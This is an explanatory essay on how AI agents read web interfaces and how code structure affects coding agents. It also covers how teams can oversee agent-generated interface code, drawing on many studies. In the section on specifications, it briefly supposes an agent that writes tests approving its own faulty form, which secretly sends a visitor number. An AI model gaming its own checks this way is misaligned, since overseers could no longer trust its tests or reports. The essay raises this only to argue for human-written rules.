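An agent that operates a page can look at a screenshot, the HTML or the accessibility tree. Suppose three developers each build a Send button. The first uses HTML's button element. The second uses a div, which is a box with no meaning of its own. They style it to look like a button and use a separate script to handle clicks. The third draws the button on a canvas.

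| Version | Screenshot | HTML | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button element | A Send button | A button containing "Send" | A button named "Send" |
| Styled div | A Send button | A box containing "Send" | The text "Send", with no role |
| Canvas | A Send button | A canvas element | Nothing about the button |

An agent that reads only the tree has little reason to click the second version and can't tell that the third exists. It can find all three in a screenshot, but Kulikowski and More point out that it still can't see what the button will do. They say modern agents therefore check a list of controls from the DOM and the tree against the screenshot. They advise developers to use the button element or, failing that, to give the div the role of a button.

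An agent could drop flexbox and compute every coordinate itself, fixing the button at 269 pixels, for example, and each control would still appear in the accessibility tree with its role and name. Moving to a canvas loses much more, because the developer then has to rebuild the roles and names separately. *Coati* (2026) describes a phone agent that reads the tree first and has a model interpret the screenshot only when the tree is no use, as with games and custom canvases. Each interpretation takes one to two thousand output tokens.

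The tree can also leave out a control's state. *TreeMind* (2025) presents a tool that reproduces bugs in Android apps from written reports. In one app, a switch had the same description whether it was on or off. Without screenshots, the tool's overall success rate fell from 64.5% to 45.2%.

Such gaps are common. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined a 2024 collection of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. Of the elements that needed a written description, such as icons without text, only 57% had one. Among input controls, such as text fields and switches, only 27% did. Some of the undescribed images were probably decorative, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

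Tests on the same collection may overstate how well agents perform. Tappable icons and other graphics without text were 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions if the recorded tasks used them than if they were on the same screens but unused. An agent could therefore do well on these tasks but have more trouble with the rest of the app.

### Summary, source or picture

In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same 330 office tasks, such as filtering lists and ordering items, with different views of the page. The HTML included layout information from the CSS.

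| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | Can't read images |
| *Input tokens per step (GPT-5.1)* | 6,720 | 56,653 | 7,446 |

The two stronger models did much better with the HTML, and the two weaker ones did worse. The weaker gpt-oss-20b often tried to use elements that didn't exist, apparently because it lost track of the long input. GPT-5.1 tried less often to click elements covered by others. Enomoto and colleagues think it used the CSS to work out which element was on top.

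This partly supports the developers who want agents to work at a lower level, since the capable models did better with the detailed source than with only the summary. But HTML is still highly structured, and reading it takes many more tokens. Over the maximum of 15 steps, GPT-5.1 would read about 850,000 tokens of HTML, compared with 100,000 from the tree.

A shorter summary of the interface can make agents more successful. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) removed repetition from the accessibility tree and grouped related elements. On a set of desktop tasks, this cut the input to 22% of its former length and raised the success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and turns a phone screen into a short list of possible actions. One item is to tap the Wi-Fi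 switch, with a note that it is on and that tapping will turn it off. The system can write that note only if the app reports the switch's state, which the app in *TreeMind* didn't do.

Adding a screenshot to the tree helped only slightly in the office tasks. The same was true on phones. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models on 75 phone tasks. One of them, o4-mini, completed 22 tasks with text alone and 25 with text and screenshots, while the average model cost of a successful run rose from under 1 cent to 19 cents. Screenshots aren't always so expensive, since in the office tasks they added only about 700 tokens per step.

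In about a third of the phone tasks, the agent failed because it couldn't retrieve the app's interface as text. Screenshots didn't help in these runs. The agent could see the button in the picture, but it acted by choosing an element from the text, which didn't include the button.

Agents that click on screen coordinates avoid this problem and may come to need the tree less. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on computers and phones, uses only screenshots in its main results because some apps may not provide clean structure. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that the tree also takes time to build, especially in programs with many controls. But a screenshot can't show the choices inside a closed menu.

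### Pages with better and worse structure

In *Affora*, Gao (2026) found that many agent failures were caused by those hidden choices, which appeared only after a click. Gao built sixty interface components, such as dialogs and date pickers, in plain HTML and again with each of eight popular component libraries, then gave agents the same tasks on every version. Agents succeeded in 91% of attempts with plain HTML and in 68% to 87% with the libraries. The other common causes of failure were controls with unclear roles and actions whose results hardly showed in the page's structure.

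In another experiment, correcting the roles and names raised the success rate from 43% to 67%. Adding the available choices and the current state to the page raised it further, to 90%. Appearance hardly mattered to agents that read the DOM, which completed 99.5% of their tasks across sixteen visual themes, the same as with the browser's default look.

Adding labels alone didn't help agents. With ARIA (HTML attributes that describe an element's role and state) and other structured data added to a set of test pages, they completed 45 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 before. They completed all 60 when Gao revised the interface, and again when he left it unchanged but gave them a separate file of instructions. Agents evidently need the information, but they can get it from outside the page. The drawback of a separate file is that someone must update it when the interface changes.

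Better structure also helps only where something was missing. Rewriting components that were already sound left the result at 7 successes in 40 attempts. On a test shop whose option buttons were hidden from agents, the success rate stayed at 8% under Gao's published rules, which didn't cover this fault. A new rule written for it raised the rate to 68%. Gao designed the rules and ran the tests alone. The tests used small and mid-sized models, so stronger agents might cope better with the unrepaired pages.

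In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the interface that the agent sees. For example, they added buttons for turning and moving an image that users had to rotate by dragging. With all the changes, the success rate of the model Qwen3-VL rose from 13% to 59%, and that of another agent, Agent-S3, from 21% to 61%. The tasks deliberately used the parts of the interface that had changed, so the gain across a whole app would be smaller. People who compared screenshots and recorded steps from the two versions mostly saw no difference in quality.

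Kulikowski and More say that everything they recommend for agents also makes a site better for people. But an agent can succeed on a page that some people can't use. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 60 everyday tasks on Windows. It completed 78% of them normally but only 42% when limited to the keyboard, which many blind people use to operate a computer. A team that tests a page only with an agent that isn't limited to the keyboard could easily miss a control that keyboard users can't reach.

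### Agents as maintainers

Meaningful names in code seem to help models as well as people. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the names in a set of programs with uninformative ones. GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising the programs fell from 87% to 59%, although the code still did the same thing.

Summarising code is easier than changing it safely. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models were asked to tidy up 5,000 short Python programs without changing their behaviour, and each program's tests were then run. The researchers sorted the programs by CodeHealth, a score that falls when code has features people find hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. The table shows the share of programs that the models broke.

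| Model | Healthy code | Unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

All five medium-sized models in the study broke healthy code less often. The differences for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code were too small to distinguish from chance, but these two worked on only 1,000 of the programs, so a real difference is still possible. Claude Code also made mostly cautious changes, such as renaming variables, which gave it fewer chances to break anything.

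The programs came from coding competitions and had 60 to 120 lines, so they are a poor stand-in for an app. Two of the study's four authors work for CodeScene, which developed the CodeHealth score.

Trivedi and Schmitt took six whole projects and made a second version of each, either tidying a messy project or making a tidy one messier, while keeping its behaviour the same. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, or 660 runs in total. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so tidiness made practically no difference to correctness, though it did affect the amount of work.

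| Tasks | Input tokens on cleaner code | Returns to files already edited |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 | −7% | −34% |
| Changes across several modules | −11% | −51% |
| Changes in one complicated piece of code | +2% | −20% |

In one task, the messier version of a Java library had two functions, each several hundred lines long. In the cleaner version, each passed its work to about ten small functions with descriptive names. The agent could search for the right name and go straight to that function, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In another project, the cleanup had added small functions around the important code without simplifying it, and the agent used 8% more input tokens.

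Results varied widely, and the messier version was cheaper on 11 of the 27 tasks designed to show a difference. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to define clean code. They still report that cleaner code didn't raise the pass rate, which doesn't help to sell the tool.

The savings could grow over a project's life, which this study didn't measure because each task started from a fresh copy. Trivedi and Schmitt point to SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents kept extending their own programs. The code ended up 2.3 times as long as comparable code that people maintained. If agents let the structure decay, they have to read more for every later change and may make more mistakes.

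On this evidence, smaller models make fewer mistakes when they change well-structured code, while for stronger agents the clearest benefit is less work. These findings don't settle the dispute over frameworks, because neither study compared React with plain browser code, and Lawson's benchmark covered only building a new site. Bien's preference for plain browser code also depends on structure. Bien points out that custom elements all have the same kinds of attributes, properties, events and slots (places to insert content), so an agent knows how to use one it has never seen. A React component can accept any inputs its author chose, and these may change between versions. This is a good argument for a shared standard, which is itself an abstraction that agents rely on.

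### Moving up a layer to make slides

Some developers have had better results by having agents work at a higher level of abstraction. Kapoor (2026), in *HTML is All You Need (for Agents to Make Graphics)*, describes how his company, Nori Agentic, makes slides, documents and video. Its agents write HTML and CSS, and the browser places everything. Programs such as PowerPoint and Figma are designed for people who drag objects around a canvas, and agents that work this way often produce overlapping objects and unreadable text. Kapoor compares this to asking a person to draw a pelican by typing out the coordinates of every curve.

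A sample slide in the write-up of the talk has a heading and two equal panels. The CSS asks for a grid with two columns, a 24-pixel gap and a total width of at most 1,100 pixels. On a screen 1,280 pixels wide, the browser makes each panel

(1,100 − 24) ÷ 2 = 538 pixels wide

and starts them at 90 and 652. If someone wants a third panel, the agent adds it and changes the number of columns to three. The browser then makes each panel about 351 pixels wide and starts them at roughly 90, 465 and 839. An agent using fixed coordinates would have to change the width of both existing panels, move the second and calculate the position of the third.

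A slide usually has one known size, so it doesn't need the main strength of layout rules, their ability to handle screens that nobody tested. The rules do make the slide easier to write and change. But an agent could also calculate the three positions with a few lines of its own code, and Kapoor offers no controlled comparison. He estimates that a ten-hour slide deck takes about 25 minutes of human work without the formatting, but this figure doesn't separate the benefit of HTML from the benefit of using an agent. CSS panels can also overlap or overflow if the agent chooses bad sizes.

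The form in which an agent receives a design also affects what it writes. ERNIE 4.5, for example, hardly used absolute positioning until it had the design file. Gui and colleagues also tested an agent called F2CAgent on the same task. It matched the designs more closely than ERNIE 4.5 did when prompted directly with both the picture and the file, but it placed 14% of the positioned elements by coordinates, compared with 3% for ERNIE 4.5. A team that wants layout rules may therefore have to supply the design as relations, or at least tell the agent to look for them.

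### Which abstractions gain or lose value

The evidence is uneven, but it suggests a rough sorting.

| Abstraction | Value when agents do the work | Main reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter ways to write the same code | Falls | Agents write long code cheaply | Developers' reports |
| Editors for placing objects by hand | Falls | Agents handle text better than dragging | Mostly Kapoor's experience |
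| Layout rules | Stays about the same | They cover untested screens and simplify later changes | Good arguments, but no direct comparison with agents' own layout code |
| Clear names and small functions | Stays about the same | Agents find the right place sooner | Controlled studies with modest effects, none on interface code |
| Roles, names and states in the page | Rises | Agents now use them as well as assistive software | Controlled experiments, mostly with small or older models |
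| Written layout requirements | Rises | Agents can't infer them from one picture | One large test, in which they greatly improved the code |

The entry for roles, names and states is the most likely to change as models improve. Agents that work well from pixels alone would depend less on this information, but people who use screen readers would still need it just as much.

Component libraries lose some value because agents can write a menu or a date picker quickly, and in Gao's tests every library did worse than plain HTML. But when a library has a fault, its maintainers can fix it for many apps with one release. If every team has an agent write its own date picker, each team has to discover separately that other agents can't use it.

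## What people need in order to oversee generated interface code

Agents can work with code that no person would want to read, but the team that releases an interface is still responsible for what it does. How much of the code people have to understand depends on what they are trying to find out. Oversight includes four tasks:

- **Judging the result** means deciding whether the screen is what the team wanted.
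- **Finding a cause** means working out why something went wrong.
- **Predicting a change** means knowing what else an edit will affect.
- **Detecting hidden behaviour** means noticing what a page does that doesn't show on the screen.

### Two sign-up forms that look the same

Suppose two agents each build a sign-up form with a box for an email address and a button labelled "Join". The plain form uses HTML's button element and sends only what the visitor typed:

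email = ana@example.com

The faulty form uses a styled div that responds to a mouse or a finger but not to a keyboard. It also has a hidden field, which the browser submits but doesn't draw, so it sends two values:

email = ana@example.com, visitor = 48213

Until someone uses the keyboard, the two forms look identical at every width, in every language and at every text size. In the earlier notation, R(plain form, environment) = R(faulty form, environment) for every such environment. Taking more screenshots or using a better judge of them therefore won't tell the forms apart, but other checks can.

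| Check | Reveals the extra value | Reveals the keyboard fault |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of screenshots | No | No |
| Signing up with a mouse | No | No |
| Watching network traffic during a sign-up | Yes | No |
| Signing up with only a keyboard | No | Yes |
| Reading the accessibility tree | No | Probably, because the div has no role |
| Reading the code | Yes, if the reader notices | Yes, if the reader notices |

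Watching the traffic shows only what the form sent that time. If the code adds the visitor number only for people in one country, a test run elsewhere will miss it, but someone reading the code could see the condition. Hidden fields also have legitimate uses, such as carrying a security token, so someone who finds one can't tell whether the form is faulty without knowing what the form was supposed to send.

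The keyboard fault is realistic. In *CodeA11y*, Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers, nearly all students, change the Kubernetes and BBC News websites. Each used the AI assistant GitHub Copilot on one site and no AI on the other. One task was to add a mailing-list form, which got the top grade only if it had proper labels and worked from the keyboard. The instructions mentioned neither requirement, as is common in real projects.

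None of the 16 developers asked Copilot for accessible code, including the two who knew the accessibility guidelines. Copilot sometimes added correct labels anyway by following patterns elsewhere on the site, but some developers deleted them. Overall, accessibility did not differ significantly with and without Copilot. Automatic checkers also missed some faults, such as blank image descriptions, which they accepted because a blank description normally marks an image as decoration.

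Mowar and colleagues then built an extension that prompts the assistant to write accessible code by default, reports errors from a checker and reminds the developer of unfinished steps. In a second experiment, 20 other developers were significantly more likely to produce accessible code with it than with ordinary Copilot. The assistants tested are now old, and current agents may do better without being asked. But the extension worked partly by adding a requirement that the developers hadn't thought to state.

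### Which tasks need readable code

| Task | What can work without reading the code | What readable code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the result | Looking at the page and using it | Very little |
| Finding a cause | Asking an agent to diagnose the fault, then running tests | A way to check the diagnosis, or to take over if the agent fails |
| Predicting a change | Making the change on a copy, then testing and rendering it | Warning of effects that the tests don't cover |
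| Detecting hidden behaviour | Network, keyboard and other checks for known risks | A chance to find a risk that nobody listed |

Judging the result can still be difficult, since a screen may match its design and be wrong for the product. *Fragments* (2026), on Martin Fowler's website, describes a reviewer who ran a council on programming interfaces at Firebase for five and a half years. In its most valuable comments, the council pointed out, for instance, that a proposal contradicted how people had learned to think about an earlier release. Similarly, a designer could object to the Join button without opening a file if every other page calls the action "Subscribe".

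Some teams have stopped diagnosing faults by reading the code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that coding agents produced code faster than developers could understand it, so working code entered products before anyone could explain it. When a fault appeared, some developers gave the code back to an agent and relied on regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. One developer said that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". Regression tests would catch later damage to the plain form, but they would not expose the faulty form if it had sent the visitor number since its first release.

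### The case for reading less

Some companies already produce too much code for the old kind of review. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped an average of eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2024. Infobae reported that, according to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The rise in one quarter is so steep that the two figures may not count the same things.

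Suppose a colleague needed half an hour to read one engineer's daily code in 2024. At the same speed, eight times as much code would take 4 hours to read, and 45 times as much would take 22.5 hours. In half an hour, the colleague could read only an eighth of the code in the first case and about 2% in the second. More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished work, and The Decoder calls the real productivity gain unclear, but reviewers have to deal with the extra code whether or not it is useful.

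In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) argues that people will stop reading most code line by line once they have another good reason to trust it. Two years earlier, he had advised developers to review every line. He now thinks every change needs some review and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it, but that an agent can do much of the reading. Osmani acknowledges that he isn't neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes code.

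He says that an automated reviewer at Anthropic checks nearly every proposed change, and that engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The models that looked for faults in screenshots had a much worse record, although engineers may not mark all of the reviewer's wrong findings. The reviewer can't approve changes, so a person still decides whether to merge the code and how closely to read it first.

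Anthropic also estimates that the automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, if it had checked every change. This is a useful gain, because people had already missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got past both people and the automated reviewer. Osmani suspects that code that fails in production often looks fine in the list of changes.

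How quickly a team can stop reading depends, in his view, on two costs: checking work that nobody has read, and undoing a failure that the checks miss. A small calculation shows how much the second can vary on a single screen. Suppose that reading a piece of code takes 10 minutes and lowers the chance of releasing a serious fault from 2% to 1%. Reading is then worthwhile if undoing the fault would cost more than

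10 minutes ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours

A team can quickly correct a misplaced Join button. But if a hidden field in the form has sent visitors' numbers for a month, the team can delete its own copies but can't undo the collection, and it may have to inform everyone affected. This suggests that someone should read the code that submits the form, even if nobody reads the code that positions it.

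Willison (2026) quotes Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang on the Claude Code team's practice. They would rather ask what could go wrong with a change, and which automated or human check should catch it, than ask "did a human read the code?" For the sign-up form, a traffic test can catch extra data, a keyboard test can catch a button that doesn't work from the keyboard, and a designer can catch confusing wording.

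Sul and Ré, who removed a framework from their megakernel, go further: "We scrutinize the spec and the oracle, not the diff." A diff is the list of lines that a change adds or removes. The team would write down its intentions, including rules that must always hold. Two such rules would be enough to reject the faulty form:

1. A sign-up sends the email address and no other field.
2. A person can complete the sign-up using only a keyboard.

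The first rule states everything the form may send, so a test based on it would reject the visitor number whatever the agent called the field, provided the test caused the form to send it. A list of forbidden fields would catch only the ones somebody had anticipated. Both rules are also much easier to read than the form's code.

Sul and Ré ask who writes the tests and what checks them. If the agent that built the faulty form also wrote its tests, it could easily write a test that expects both values. A person should therefore write or at least read the rules. But none of the 16 developers in the Copilot experiment asked for accessibility, so a specification they wrote might well have omitted the keyboard rule.

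### What people understand of code they didn't write

Opponents argue that people who stop writing and reading code gradually lose the ability to judge it. Researchers call this loss cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) distinguishes cognitive debt, the erosion of developers' shared understanding, from technical debt, which lies in the code itself, and intent debt, the loss of recorded goals and reasons. Sul and Ré's proposal would reduce intent debt because the team would have to write down its goals, but it could still leave the team with excellent specifications and nobody who understands the program.

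Review has also helped people learn about a program. Osmani cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% were about defects. The rest were about things like teaching, sharing context, better approaches and the team's norms. An automated reviewer that found every defect would therefore replace only a small part of what people did for one another in review.

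*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 54 computer science students were asked to build a variant of tic-tac-toe in HTML, CSS and JavaScript. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

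The agent group built more accurate games in less time. Each student then answered questions about their own code with the files closed, seeing only any snippet included in the question.

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Which names and elements does your code contain? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this code for? | 63% | 86% |
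| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent group could barely recognise its own code, since guessing would get 50% on the first question. The gap on the code's purpose is more worrying for oversight. A reviewer can normally open the file, but a person looking for the cause of a fault needs to know what each part is supposed to do.

The two groups did equally well at predicting what a change would do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a site behaves. The changes were small and had visible effects, such as removing the setting that centred the page. The experiment didn't test edits that affect screens the person doesn't know exist, which can happen in a large app.

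All the students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their games, using only the chatbot. The agent group started with better games but did not finish with significantly better ones. In a statistical model, the better starting code raised the agent group's results by about 18 percentage points, and the group's weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. These are only estimates of cause and effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not the level of understanding.

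Students could preview the page as they worked, and two in the agent group said the preview left them with no desire to review the changes. Two comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that relying on renderings is risky, because people who see a page that looks right may be less likely to look for faults that only the code or a special test would reveal.

The seven students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits go through automatically. Both groups were small, and the students who accepted edits file by file already knew more about web development. They still scored below the chatbot group's average. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that nobody has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

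Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how well people find faults in code they wrote themselves, code they produced with an AI chat and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java function alone and another with the chat, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four faults in each function the participant had produced and five in the unseen one.

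| | Written alone | Written with AI chat | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Reported faults that weren't faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Time spent writing | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |

The AI chat saved participants about 10 minutes of writing and added half a minute to their search for faults. But they missed one fault in five in the code they wrote with AI, compared with about one in nine in the code they wrote alone.

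The readers in the last column are closest to the position of a colleague who has to approve an agent's code. They missed a third of the faults, even though the functions were short and they knew there were faults to find. Reviewers at work don't know whether the code has faults and have much more of it to read, so they may well miss more.

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own functions, but for only 34% in the functions they had written with AI. They took the test soon after writing the code. After several months they might have forgotten both sets of functions, and the gap could shrink. It could also grow in a larger program, where someone who had written the code would know how its parts fit together.

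Participants didn't spend the time they saved on extra checks. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one recalled, "tests pass, zap, done." The screen recordings also showed no obvious difference in how participants verified the two kinds of code.

The evidence from Java applies only indirectly to interfaces, because a person checking a web page can see many faults in the rendering that a Java programmer has to find by reading the code. The rendering doesn't help with the faulty sign-up form, because nothing on the screen is wrong.

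Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report a randomised trial in which 52 developers, mostly junior engineers, learned a programming library that was new to them. In Anthropic's account of the trial, those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The largest gap was on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

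How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more interested in learning from the start. The trial also used a Python library unrelated to layout. It is most relevant to newcomers, who may have to judge an agent's work in a framework they have never used without help.

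*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) found no comparable harm when a different person took over the code. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI assistants. New developers were then randomly assigned one of the results and extended it without AI. Whether the original code had been written with AI assistants made no significant difference to how long the new developers took or to the quality of their code.

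This result is encouraging, but Borg and colleagues collected the data in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and none of their measures concerned the appearance or behaviour of the interface. They also cite research by He and others on 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. The code in those projects became more complex, and analysis tools gave many more warnings about it.

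These findings are compatible because AI assistance can leave code about as easy for a stranger to work on as code written without it, while its nominal author knows less about it. The original developer then has less of an advantage in fixing urgent faults, which affects a team that relies on that person more than one that already passes code between developers.

### Views between the prompt and the code

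People have options between reading only the prompt and reading every line of code. Some developers want agents to translate a program into whatever form a person thinks best in, such as a diagram, a timeline or a set of working controls. An agent would update this view as the code changed, and the person could edit the program through it. Earlier diagrams of software often failed because people had to update them by hand.

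*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested one such view with 16 developers. Eight saw a live graph of the program's functions and how they were related, alongside a chat with a coding agent. The other eight had only the chat. All 16 made three changes to a Python text-formatting program, each building on the one before, and then answered questions about it.

Every attempt passed all of its tests, but the median score on the main questions was only 6 out of 16 in the graph group and 5.5 in the chat group. Passing the tests therefore showed very little about how well the developers understood what they had built. The two groups also understood different things. Each earned 44 points in total on these questions, but the graph group earned 37 for relationships between parts and 7 for exact places in the code, while the chat group earned 27 and 17.

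The graph may have helped as the program grew. Developers with only the chat typically took 4.5 minutes longer on the later changes than on the first, while those with the graph took about half a minute longer. Each group had only eight people, so this result is tentative but worth testing in a larger study. A language model also graded the answers, and no human checked its grades.

The eight developers used the graph mostly for viewing, making only 4 of their 47 requests through it and typing the rest in the chat. All eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. A better view helps only if people use it, and they have little reason to use it when they can see that the tests pass.

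A view can also be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the graph from the program's files, so the graph needed checking as well. If a similar graph of the faulty form showed only "Join sends email address", a reviewer would not see that the form also sends the visitor number. A safer view of an interface would be based on data from the browser. It could list every value that a form sends, where each one goes and which controls a person can reach with the Tab key. A program can record all of this exactly, and someone who has never read JavaScript could spot the visitor number in the list.

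### How abstractions reduce the checking

The choice of layer affects how much a person has to check. If the Join button is an HTML button element in an ordinary form, the browser makes it work from the keyboard. If the page also has no scripts, the form's HTML lists every field the form can submit. A reviewer can confirm both facts by reading a few lines.

If an agent draws the same form on a canvas, its code has to handle typing, moving between controls, pressing the button and sending the data. This may be no harder for the agent to write, but the reviewer can no longer rely on the browser for any of these behaviours. Someone has to test each one or read the code that produces it.

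Layout rules help because a reviewer who has read the rule doesn't have to check how the browser applies it at each width. An agent's own layout code could be just as short and clear, but the reviewer would have to test it or trust that it works.

This argument is weaker for React and similar frameworks. They can use the same HTML button, and a reviewer who doesn't know the framework has more to learn. Bien's plain browser code might be easier to oversee on a small site because there are fewer packages to audit. Shorter code may also be easier to oversee. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, people in the agent group with shorter JavaScript files understood their code better, although this is only a correlation.

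How much of this help a team needs also depends on the project. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* considers what is at stake, how long the code will last and how many people have to understand it. A lone developer building a prototype with no users can rely mostly on tests and accept code that is hard to read. Once a sign-up form collects real addresses and several people maintain it, the team has much more reason to insist on the button element and to have someone read the code that sends the data.
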